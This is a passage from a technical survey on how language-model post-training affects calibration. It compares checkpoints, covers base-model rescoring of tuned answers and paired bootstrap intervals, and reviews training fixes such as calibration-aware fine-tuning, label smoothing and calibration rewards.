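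Resolution is harder to measure when confidence is saturated. If most answers have more than 99% confidence, they all fall in the same one of ten equal-width bins, and resolution looks close to zero even if answers with 99.9% confidence are right more often than those with 99.1%. Adaptive bins reduce this problem. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes them as concentrating on the regions where a model makes its predictions. AUROC avoids the problem because it doesn't use bins.

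### Intervals for the difference between models

Separate error bars for each model are a poor guide to whether two models differ, because both answer the same questions and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasting models by the average difference between their squared errors on each question, which removes the variation that comes from difficulty. Suppose the squared errors of two models have a standard deviation of 0.25 each and a correlation of 0.6. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the difference in Brier score is ±0.014 if the evaluator pairs the questions and ±0.022 otherwise.

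ECE has no value for a single question, so its interval requires a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw N questions at random with replacement from the N questions that both models answered.
2. Take both models' answers to the drawn questions, and keep the copies when a question comes up twice.
3. Compute ECE for each model and subtract.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

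The same resamples can be used for AUROC, the Brier score and its parts. If the metric covers all answer options, the evaluator should still resample whole questions, because the four options of one question are not independent. If the metric includes a fitted temperature, the evaluator should fit that temperature on separate questions. Resampling adds noise that pushes ECE up further, so on a small test the interval for the Brier score is more trustworthy than the one for ECE.

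Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether ECE changes when an answer moves from the assistant's turn to the user's, but they report no confidence intervals for the gaps between base and tuned models. An interval is most needed for Llama 3.1 70B, where the gap is 0.052.

### A minimum set of metrics

A base–chat comparison should report the following for each model, with a paired interval for every difference:

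- accuracy, and average confidence minus accuracy, which shows the direction of the error
- ECE, with the type and number of bins and whether it covers the chosen answer or all options
- the Brier score with its reliability, resolution and uncertainty
- AUROC
- the Brier score after fitting a separate temperature to each model on the same held-out questions

If a results table has room for only two columns besides accuracy, the best choice is average confidence minus accuracy together with AUROC.

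## Comparing checkpoints and swapping the model that scores an answer

Post-training has several stages, and a calibration gap between a base model and its chat-tuned version doesn't show which stage caused it. Two methods help locate the cause without training a large model. The first is to measure every published checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) of a training run in the same way. The second is to have the base model score the chat-tuned model's answers. The answers and their correctness stay the same, and only the source of the confidence changes.

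### What two checkpoints can show

The simplest version compares only the first and last checkpoints. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, did this for three pairs of models on ARC-Easy (grade-school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They took token confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. For stated confidence, they fixed the likeliest option as the answer and then asked the model for the probability that it was right. The last two columns are calculated from their averages:

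| Model and test | Token ECE, base | Token ECE, tuned | Stated ECE, base | Stated ECE, tuned | Stated confidence minus accuracy, base | Stated confidence minus accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.353 | 0.228 | −0.310 | −0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.044 | 0.213 | 0.408 | 0.298 | −0.120 | −0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.591 | 0.470 | −0.578 | −0.435 |
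| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.119 | −0.035 | 0.104 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.012 | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.253 | 0.318 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.051 | 0.152 | 0.249 | 0.276 | −0.095 | 0.230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.330 | 0.085 | −0.330 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.166 | 0.237 | −0.159 | 0.234 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.159 | −0.240 | 0.152 |

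Token ECE rises in all nine rows, while the ECE of stated confidence falls in six. But stated confidence rises relative to accuracy in all nine. On ARC-Easy, both versions of Llama were right 82.2% of the time, and average stated confidence went from 49.2% to 90.4%. The ECE of stated confidence fell because 90.4 is closer to 82.2 than 49.2 is, even though the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

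In eight of the nine rows, the base model stated less confidence than its accuracy justified. This is only weak evidence of caution, because a base model that picked confidence levels with little regard to the question would also average well below its accuracy on an easy test. So it is also only weak evidence against the pretraining-text account, which predicts that base models will sound too certain.

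### An early comparison of stages

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked calibration through pretraining and post-training in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. For pretraining they used Pythia, a family of small open models with many published checkpoints. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calibration generally improved during training. Both accuracy and calibration improved markedly when the model had to predict the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia text. On MMLU, ECE fell while accuracy stayed close to chance. A model can get a low ECE at chance accuracy by giving each of the four answer letters a probability of about 25%, so the MMLU result shows little about whether Pythia was more confident when it was right.

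To study post-training, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on two sets of example conversations, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca from 175 human-written tasks, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. Supervised fine-tuning generally harmed calibration, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and the harm grew over three epochs (passes through the data). On MMLU, however, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one epoch and got worse only later. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it improved at first because it was learning to follow instructions.

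They attribute the difference between the two datasets to diversity, because Alpaca's responses formed tight clusters in meaning and OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. This explanation is plausible, but the sets also differ in who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't isolate diversity.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model, and ECE hardly changed. This is limited evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration. They ran PPO with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and in their own tests LoRA had prevented most of the calibration damage from supervised fine-tuning. Comparing full supervised fine-tuning with LoRA-based RLHF therefore changes both the training method and the training stage. RLHF also started from a model that was already badly calibrated, which left less room for further harm.

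### The Llama line and the Mistral line

He et al. used MMLU to test published checkpoints from two training runs. Their prompts had no solved examples and put the option letters in brackets. One run, from the AlpacaFarm project, trained Llama 7B with supervised fine-tuning and PPO. The other trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning on the UltraChat conversation dataset, followed by DPO, which produced the chat model Zephyr.

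Confidence in the chosen letter rose at both stages in the Llama line, but in the Mistral line it stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply at DPO. The supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. The probability of opening with a bracket, which estimates format uncertainty, changed by varying amounts at every stage in both lines.

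The preference-tuning account predicts the Mistral result but not the Llama result. Understanding why supervised fine-tuning should preserve calibration helps determine whether the two results conflict.

### From a proper loss to calibrated answers

A *proper loss* is one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. Cross-entropy is proper, but a reward for right answers is not. Nakkiran and colleagues use this property to explain calibration in three steps.

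The first step links calibration to the loss. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a total probability of c, counting all wordings together, and that answer is right on a share a of such questions. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by e^τ and rescale everything to sum to 1. The expected loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau)=\log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\bigr)-a\tau$$

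At τ = 0, the slope of this curve is c − a. If confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, the slope is 0.1, so a small negative τ reduces the loss. The best value is τ = −0.44, which lowers confidence to 60%. If confidence already equals accuracy, no value of τ reduces the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction based on its own confidence lowers its loss.

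The second step is to assume that pretraining has already made any correction that is easy for the model to learn. A theorem about smaller and slightly larger networks makes this plausible but doesn't prove it for language models.

The third step is to establish when the correction is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. Before writing anything, it therefore needs the probability that its final answer will be "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if this probability is available after every token, a small addition to the network can compute the correction.

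They also tested the idea on grade-school mathematics. Using five Qwen2.5 base models and three response styles, they trained a small adapter to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Where the adapter predicted this well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and style, all from one model family, but an evaluator could use it to predict calibration on questions without known answers.

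For supervised fine-tuning, the argument strictly implies calibration only on the kind of text used in training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where popular text is often wrong. The argument also requires training to stop before the loss on new text begins to rise. They say developers of language models usually watch for this, whereas developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which would explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

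The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't imply that calibration must get worse. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three models from the Mistral and Zephyr line, using agreement among 50 samples as the confidence score. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. An earlier study by He and colleagues found the same with option letters, so the result in this line doesn't depend on the choice of confidence score. But both studies used the same base model and training recipe, so they are closer to one independent case than two.

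### Four stages of OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a useful third case because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage. Tan and colleagues measured the 7B version on TriviaQA after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Token confidence here is the average probability of the answer's tokens. Semantic entropy measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over different meanings, and Tan and colleagues rescaled it to a confidence between 0 and 1. The ECE values were:

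| Confidence score | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

They report that token confidence was better calibrated in the base model than in all three later checkpoints, but they plot the base model's calibration without giving an ECE. Token ECE had reached 77% of its final value by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and RLVR added the rest. This pattern is closer to the Llama line than to the Mistral line.

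The other two scores improved over the same stages. Tan and colleagues think stated confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which would explain why it scored worst at the least trained checkpoint. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the data can't show whether the model also became less overconfident. An evaluator who had measured only stated confidence would have concluded that preference fine-tuning improves calibration.

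### Why the studies blame different stages

For scores computed from token probabilities or repeated samples, the results so far are:

| Study and base model | Score | Supervised fine-tuning | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | Next-token probability | Worse with more epochs | PPO: little change |
| He and colleagues, Llama 7B | Option letter | Confidence rises | PPO: rises further |
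| He and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Option letter | No change | DPO: confidence jumps |
| Nakkiran and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Agreement of 50 samples | Still fairly well calibrated | DPO: clearly worse |
| Tan and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | Average token probability | Worse | DPO and RLVR: somewhat worse again |

The label "supervised fine-tuning" covers very different kinds of training. A small experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the content matters. They trained Llama 7B on a toy task in which it had to pick the option that matched a given English word, and then tested its calibration on MMLU. In one version, the training signal concerned only the format, such as "(A)" instead of "It's (A)". In another it concerned only the choice of letter, and in a third it concerned both. They tried each version with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO:

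| Training signal | Toy-task accuracy, supervised | Toy-task accuracy, DPO | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.3% | 70.3% | Good with five solved examples |
| Format only | 63.5% | 95.8% | Close to the base model with five examples |
| Choice only | 100% | 100% | Overconfident, most of all with DPO |
| Both | 100% | 99.95% | Overconfident |

Supervised training on the choice alone used cross-entropy, the same proper loss as in pretraining, but still made the model overconfident on MMLU. This is consistent with the theory, because the trained model is always right on the toy task, so near-total confidence is calibrated there. The model remains that confident on MMLU, where the questions are different and it is often wrong.

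DPO did no visible harm when the two responses in each pair made the same choice and differed only in format. So the damage seems to depend on how the paired responses differ as well as on the algorithm. The experiment used one model and one artificial task, and He and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

The source of the examples may also matter because training on a model's replies can reproduce its overconfidence. Suppose answer A is right 80% of the time, but a preference-tuned model gives it in 97% of its replies. A student model that learns perfectly from those replies will also give A 97% of the time. Its loss on the examples will be as low as possible, but it will be overconfident by 17 points on the real questions. Some of the harm that studies attribute to supervised fine-tuning on machine-written data may therefore come from earlier preference fine-tuning of the model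 that wrote the data. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Alpaca with human-written conversations fits this idea as well as it fits their own explanation.

A simpler possible explanation is the number of epochs. Three passes through a small dataset can lower the training loss while raising the loss on new text, and then the argument from proper losses no longer applies. Overfitting would produce the steady worsening from epoch to epoch in Zhu and colleagues' results.

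Measurement can also create differences between OLMo 2 checkpoints, because the average token probability can rise through a change in wording alone. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.98, the average is 0.82, but the probability of the whole answer is only 0.48. A checkpoint that writes full names where an earlier one wrote surnames will look more confident, though the five short examples in Tan and colleagues' prompt should have limited this effect.

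According to the preference-tuning account, a model should stay close to calibrated after supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that this holds only if the fine-tuning examples don't teach more certainty than the test questions justify. Luo and colleagues' medical results, in which ECE was much higher once DPO had followed supervised fine-tuning, also suggest that the preference stage has a substantial effect. The model lines differ in how much calibration had worsened before that stage.

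### Letting the base model score the tuned model's answers

The second design needs only the first and last checkpoints. Tan and colleagues gave the base model the same prompt and the tuned model's answer, and used the base model's average token probability as the confidence. Since the answer doesn't change, accuracy is identical in both conditions and can't explain any difference in ECE:

| Tuned model | TriviaQA, own score | TriviaQA, base score | Natural Questions, own score | Natural Questions, base score | MMLU, own score | MMLU, base score |
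|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1725 | 0.0309 | 0.4532 | 0.2462 | 0.1071 | 0.0375 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3406 | 0.1120 | 0.5562 | 0.3161 | 0.2569 | 0.0393 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2121 | 0.0269 | 0.4404 | 0.2304 | 0.2465 | 0.0470 |

Across the paper's five datasets, the swap reduced average ECE from 0.370 to 0.164. It also worked for larger models such as Qwen2.5 72B, whose ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.209 to 0.044. But on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the base model's scores still had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.32.

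On TriviaQA, nearly all of the gain came from changing the level of confidence. When Tan and colleagues instead used labelled answers to fit one temperature to the tuned model's own score, Llama's ECE fell to 0.0226, slightly lower than with the base score. The two methods' Brier scores differed by at most 0.007 for all three models. The tuned models' confidence was too high on this dataset, but after rescaling it was about as informative as the base models'.

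Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. Passing the mapped state through the base model's output layer gave an ECE of 0.0387 for Llama on TriviaQA, close to the result of running the whole base model. They conclude that post-training preserves much of the information needed for calibration. When the map was applied to other question-answering datasets, ECE barely changed on average, whereas a temperature fitted on one dataset did clearly worse on another. This supports their conclusion, but the map was trained to match the base model's scores, so any flaw in using those scores as a standard also applies to the map.

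### How much of the drop is selection?

The most serious possible flaw is a selection effect. A model usually answers with text to which it assigns high probability, and another model will often assign the same text a lower probability. Scoring the answer with a different model can therefore lower confidence even if the two models are equally overconfident.

Suppose two models each put 85% on their favourite of four options and 5% on each of the others. Both are right 70% of the time, and they choose the same option on 80% of the questions. When they disagree, each is right 30% of the time. If the second model scores the first one's answers, the results change as follows:

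| | First model scores its own answers | Second model scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Every metric improves, although the second model is exactly as overconfident about its own answers as the first. The improvement comes from cases where the two models disagree, which lower the average confidence and point to likely errors.

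This could matter in practice. In Kim and Kang's experiment with two sets of answers, even within one model, token confidence was 0.187 higher for answers that came from the prompt used for scoring. That gives only a rough idea of the size, but it is more than the entire 0.142 fall in Llama's ECE on TriviaQA.

However, other results from Tan and colleagues limit how much selection can explain on this dataset. They found that base models were well calibrated on TriviaQA, whereas selection alone would have left them as overconfident about their own answers as the tuned models are. Also, if a base model is calibrated on its own answers but lowers its scores for another model's answers by some amount, those scores should fall below the answers' accuracy by about that amount. Llama's ECE with the base score is only 0.031, so the reduction can't be much larger than 0.03 on average, provided that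 the tuned model is at least as accurate as the base model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same argument gives an upper limit of about 0.11, half of the observed fall of 0.23 in ECE.

To measure selection properly, the evaluator should swap in both directions. Let C be average confidence, with the scorer as the first letter of the subscript and the source of the answers as the second (T for tuned, B for base):

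| | Tuned model's answers | Base model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model scores | C_TT | C_TB |
| Base model scores | C_BT | C_BB |

The effect of changing the scorer, averaged over both sets of answers, is

$$\text{training}=\tfrac12\bigl[(C_{TT}-C_{BT})+(C_{TB}-C_{BB})\bigr]$$

and the advantage that models give to their own answers is

$$\text{selection}=\tfrac12\bigl[(C_{TT}-C_{BT})-(C_{TB}-C_{BB})\bigr]$$

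In the example of two equally overconfident models, the differences are 0.16 and −0.16, so the training effect is 0 and the selection effect is 0.16. Tan and colleagues' swap gives only the left-hand column. With all four values, an evaluator could report how much of a drop is due to training.

A simpler check is to keep only the questions on which both models chose the same answer. Proskurina and colleagues did this, together with matching lengths, to compare the wording of explanations. The restriction left between 904 and 1,104 of 1,200 CommonsenseQA questions. In free text, base and tuned models rarely write identical answers, so the evaluator has to group answers by meaning or swap in both directions. The questions on which the models agree are also likely to be easier than the rest.

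A third check replaces the base model with an unrelated model of similar ability. If the unrelated model improves calibration just as much, the benefit comes from using a second model and is little evidence of what pretraining achieved. This check would be especially useful for MMLU, where the base model's probabilities for Llama had a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.180 for the tuned model's own probabilities after Luo and colleagues' temperature correction. That difference could arise because the base model has better information or because disagreement between the two models reveals errors.

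### Base scores for the output of reasoning models

The swap fails badly when the tuned model writes long chains of reasoning. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, took the outputs of five Qwen3 reasoning models and scored them with the matching base models. They tried both the probability of the final answer without the reasoning and the probability of the whole response. For comparison, they measured how often the model's answer agreed with 100 further samples. The following averages cover five models and five datasets, two of mathematics problems and three of factual questions. The calibration error here is a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so large errors count for more:

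| Confidence score | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, final answer only | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.483 |
| Base model, whole response | 0.278 | 0.252 | 0.389 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.119 | 0.133 | 0.825 |

The whole-response score had an AUROC below 0.5 for every model and dataset, which means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Rescaling the confidence values can't fix this.

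Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning, and abilities the base model lacks, make the outputs too different from what the base model would write. The results for grade-school math support this. The reasoning models got 91% of the problems right, but the final-answer score had a calibration error of 0.807. With accuracy that high, an error that large is possible only if confidence was far too low. A base model that scores a final number without seeing the working would naturally give it a low probability. The whole-response score has a different weakness. Most of its tokens belong to the reasoning, so it may mainly measure how familiar the style is to the base model.

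The study doesn't include the reasoning models' own token probabilities in this comparison. In its main experiments, those probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.655, so the swap likely made the ranking worse. This is uncertain because the 0.655 average also covers four models from other families.

These failures also help interpret the successful swaps. Scoring with a base model tends to lower confidence, which looks like better calibration when the original scores are too high but produces severe underconfidence when the tuned model is usually right. Tan and colleagues included five examples of brief answers in their prompt, which kept the tuned model's text close to what the base model might have written. For reasoning models, an evaluator would do better to sample complete answers from both models and compare how often each model's answers agree with one another.

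### Are today's base models clean controls?

Both designs assume that the base model is completely untuned. That is a safe assumption for Pythia, because its training text, the Pile, dates from 2020, before chat assistants were common. But Pythia's accuracy on MMLU is close to chance, so it is a poor control on such a test.

The boundary between base and chat-tuned models is less clear for newer models. According to the RLHF Book lecture, midtraining has made base models more flexible, and in Kim and Kang's tests the Qwen base models worked well with a chat template and a requested format. This suggests that some base models were trained on a good deal of instruction-like text. Developers may not have added that text on purpose, because the web contains many questions with answers, as well as chatbot conversations that people have posted.

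The effect on a comparison depends on what the late pretraining data contain. Instruction examples would teach the base model the answer format, so supervised fine-tuning would seem to change less than it does. Text written by preference-tuned models could distort the comparison more. If the base model learned its answers from such text, it might already have some of those models' overconfidence, which an evaluator would wrongly attribute to pretraining. For example, if a tuned model has an ECE of 0.20 and its base model would have had 0.04 without this text, post-training accounts for 80% of the error. If the text raises the base model's ECE to 0.10, post-training seems to account for only half.

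So far, there is little sign that late training data has a large effect on token confidence. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.069. Late training data might have a greater effect on how certain a model sounds, since wording is easy to imitate. None of the stage comparisons above tested this, because each started from the final base model.

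Before using a base model as a control, an evaluator can do several things:

- Look through the published data for instruction sets, chat transcripts, model-written text and training questions from benchmarks. Tan and colleagues describe OLMo 2 as fully open-source, which makes it a good candidate.
- If the developer has published a checkpoint from before the last stage of pretraining, measure it with the same prompts as the final base model. A jump in confidence between the two would make the late data a suspect, although developers often lower the learning rate in the same stage.
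- After a short reply, compare the probability of the chat template's real end-of-turn marker with that of an invented marker of similar form. A strong preference for the real one suggests that the model has seen formatted conversations.
- Repeat the comparison on an older pair of models. If the gap is much larger there, contamination of the newer base model is one possible reason, along with differences in the post-training itself.

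## Changing the training to test the cause

Comparing two checkpoints can show that calibration got worse between them, but not which part of the training caused it. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), for example, ECE rises from 0.018 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.262 for the tuned version. Between the two versions, the developer changed the data, the loss, the number of training steps and the format of the text. To find out which change matters, a researcher has to train the model at least twice, varying one of these and keeping the rest the same.

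In an experiment on preference fine-tuning, both runs should start from the same weights and use the same prompts, number of examples, and penalty for moving away from the starting model. Accuracy is harder to keep fixed because it is a result of training. The researcher can give both models the same facts to learn, report confidence minus accuracy, and check that the two accuracies end up close.

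Fixing overconfidence is also weak evidence of what caused it. A temperature of 2.5 lowers the confidence of any model, however it became overconfident. A training method that lowers ECE may do the same thing in a more complicated way. Such a method helps identify the cause only if it removes a suspected part of the original training and the model then does not become overconfident.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

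Leng and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better ("chosen") response with a worse ("rejected") one. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favoured the confident one, even if the text was a rejected response. When the rejected response had the high number and the chosen one had the low number, the models picked many more rejected responses than before. Preference data seldom contain such numbers, so the models must have generalized from something else, perhaps the annotators' dislike of hedging, which Zhou and colleagues blame for overconfidence.

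To see whether this bias matters, Leng and colleagues trained supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with two changed forms of PPO. *PPO-M* changes the reward model. It fine-tunes the model further on responses with random confidence numbers, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(R(c,h)-R(c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(r,l)-R(r,h)\bigr)$$

where R is the reward, c a chosen and r a rejected response, h and l high and low confidence, and σ the logistic function. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

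*PPO-C* keeps the original reward model but removes the stated confidence before scoring the response. It then adjusts the resulting reward r̂ according to the confidence s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here Δ is a running average of recent rewards and w is 2. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a response one point below average, the signs reverse.

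The comparison also includes a control that uses the original reward model and the same prompts as PPO-M, a quarter of whose single-turn prompts ask for a confidence. These are averages over six datasets, calculated from the published results for answers without reasoning:

| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: accuracy + ECE | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.426 | 0.94 | 0.396 | 0.95 |
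| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.411 | 0.95 | 0.401 | 0.96 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.459 | 1.00 | 0.411 | 0.97 |
| PPO-M, same prompts as the row above | 0.375 | 0.92 | 0.327 | 0.88 |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.87 | 0.353 | 0.90 |

If a model is overconfident at every level, accuracy plus ECE equals its average stated confidence.

The most informative comparison is between PPO-M and the control, because only the reward model differs. PPO-M had the lower ECE on every dataset for both models, while average accuracy differed by less than one point. So how a reward model scores stated confidence affects the confidence that the trained model states. This is the best causal evidence for the preference-tuning account as it applies to stated confidence.

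These results don't show that reward models cause most of the overconfidence in ordinary chat models. After PPO with the original reward model and prompts that asked for confidence, Llama stated 100% confidence on almost every question in two of the datasets. But with ordinary prompts, PPO hardly changed ECE. Leng and colleagues write that PPO with ordinary prompts worsened calibration, but for Llama ECE fell on four of the six datasets. Both models already stated about 95% confidence before PPO, and these runs can't show whether they learned that in pretraining or from the fine-tuning examples.

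PPO-M also does more than remove a bias, since its reward model favours low confidence on bad responses. A neutral reward would not depend on stated confidence. PPO-C with w = 0 would meet that condition, but the main experiments don't include this setting. Neither method teaches a model when to say 60%. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in s, so the best policy is always to state 0 or 10, depending on whether the response is likely to score above average. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. Llama's average AUROC barely changed, from 0.551 before PPO to 0.556 after PPO-M and 0.542 after PPO-C.

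A further experiment with DPO shows that a successful fix can mislead about the cause. Leng and colleagues added the same confidence terms to DPO and continued training a Mistral model that had already been trained with DPO. Average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264, but it also fell to 0.325 in their control, which used ordinary DPO on the same additional pairs. More than half of the improvement therefore came without the confidence terms. Under the preference-tuning account, ordinary DPO should have made calibration worse.

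### Preference collapse and its repair

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* concerns token confidence. Its explanation, preference collapse, means that a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. In symbols, for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l,

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

where π is the model's probability and P is the share of people who prefer y_w.

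The DPO objective shows why this is likely. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the optimal solution multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With even starting odds and β = 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of their combined probability, even though only 60% of people prefer it.

The researchers argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Their proposed repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is simple in its basic form. After preference fine-tuning, they train the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. They also tried an explicit penalty for calibration error, but it made little difference in this setting. The ECE values on 2,000 questions from the same sources were:

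| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |

The repair also worked on a science benchmark outside the training data, where average ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.042. The models' chat quality stayed about the same, so a model can be a good assistant without being overconfident in its answer letters.

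None of this tests whether preference collapse causes poor calibration. Training on questions with known answers should help any model that is overconfident on similar questions. The repair also worked on Vicuna, even though Vicuna itself never went through preference fine-tuning. The paper lists it as an RLHF model, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

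Varying the amount of preference collapse would directly test whether it causes overconfidence. One could train the same supervised model with DPO at several values of β, or on response pairs where the share of people who prefer one response ranges from 55% to 95%, and then measure token confidence on unrelated multiple-choice questions. If preference collapse is the cause, overconfidence should rise with the gap between the model's preference and people's. The runs would need similar accuracy, because a lower β also lets the model move further from its starting point.

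### Changing supervised fine-tuning

*Know When You're Wrong* comes closer to a controlled test of the training objective. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. The data covered seven benchmark tasks and included questions asking the model whether its own answer was correct. Supervised fine-tuning lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

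Since the starting model and the data were the same, the training objective is the natural explanation for the difference. However, the starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the supervised run is another case of repairing calibration, and the GRPO and DPO runs harmed the calibration of a model that had already had reinforcement learning. Starting all three runs from a base model would be a much better test of cause. The paper's own survey of chat models also includes an exception to its theory. GLM-4 9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.037 on three of four classification tasks.

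Supervised fine-tuning can itself cause overconfidence, depending on the examples. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted training questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size in which the share of known questions ranged from none to all. Calibration was worse when a set contained more known questions, both on the same benchmark and on two others.

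The training curves suggest why. On known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising, while on unknown questions the two rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on unknown questions was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.85 against 0.77). Unlike most of the other experiments, this one changes a suspected cause while keeping the amount of data fixed. Its weakness is that the starting models were already instruction-tuned. The effect is also hard to turn into a simple rule, since removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one benchmark and worsened it on another.

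*Label smoothing* changes the target instead of the examples. For K possible tokens and a smoothing rate β, the correct token gets a target of 1 − β + β/K instead of 1, and every other token gets β/K. With four options and β = 0.1, the target for the right letter is 0.925, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that instruction tuning clearly degrades calibration and that smoothing during this stage can maintain it. Smoothing helped much less in some settings, which the paper attributes to the model's hidden size and vocabulary size.

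This is some evidence that training towards absolute certainty contributes to the damage, because smoothing changes the target while the examples stay the same. But smoothing would lower confidence even if the original problem had another cause. Timing also seems to matter, and a method that prevents damage at one stage may do little to repair it at another. In the experiments on calibration-aware fine-tuning, smoothing applied *after* preference fine-tuning lowered average ECE only from 0.174 to 0.150, while training on the unsmoothed answers lowered it to 0.045.

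### Rewards for honest confidence

Several recent methods put calibration into the reward. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a confidence p, and receives

$$R=z-(p-z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is a, its expected reward is highest at p = a, where it equals a². A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.20 by stating 100%.

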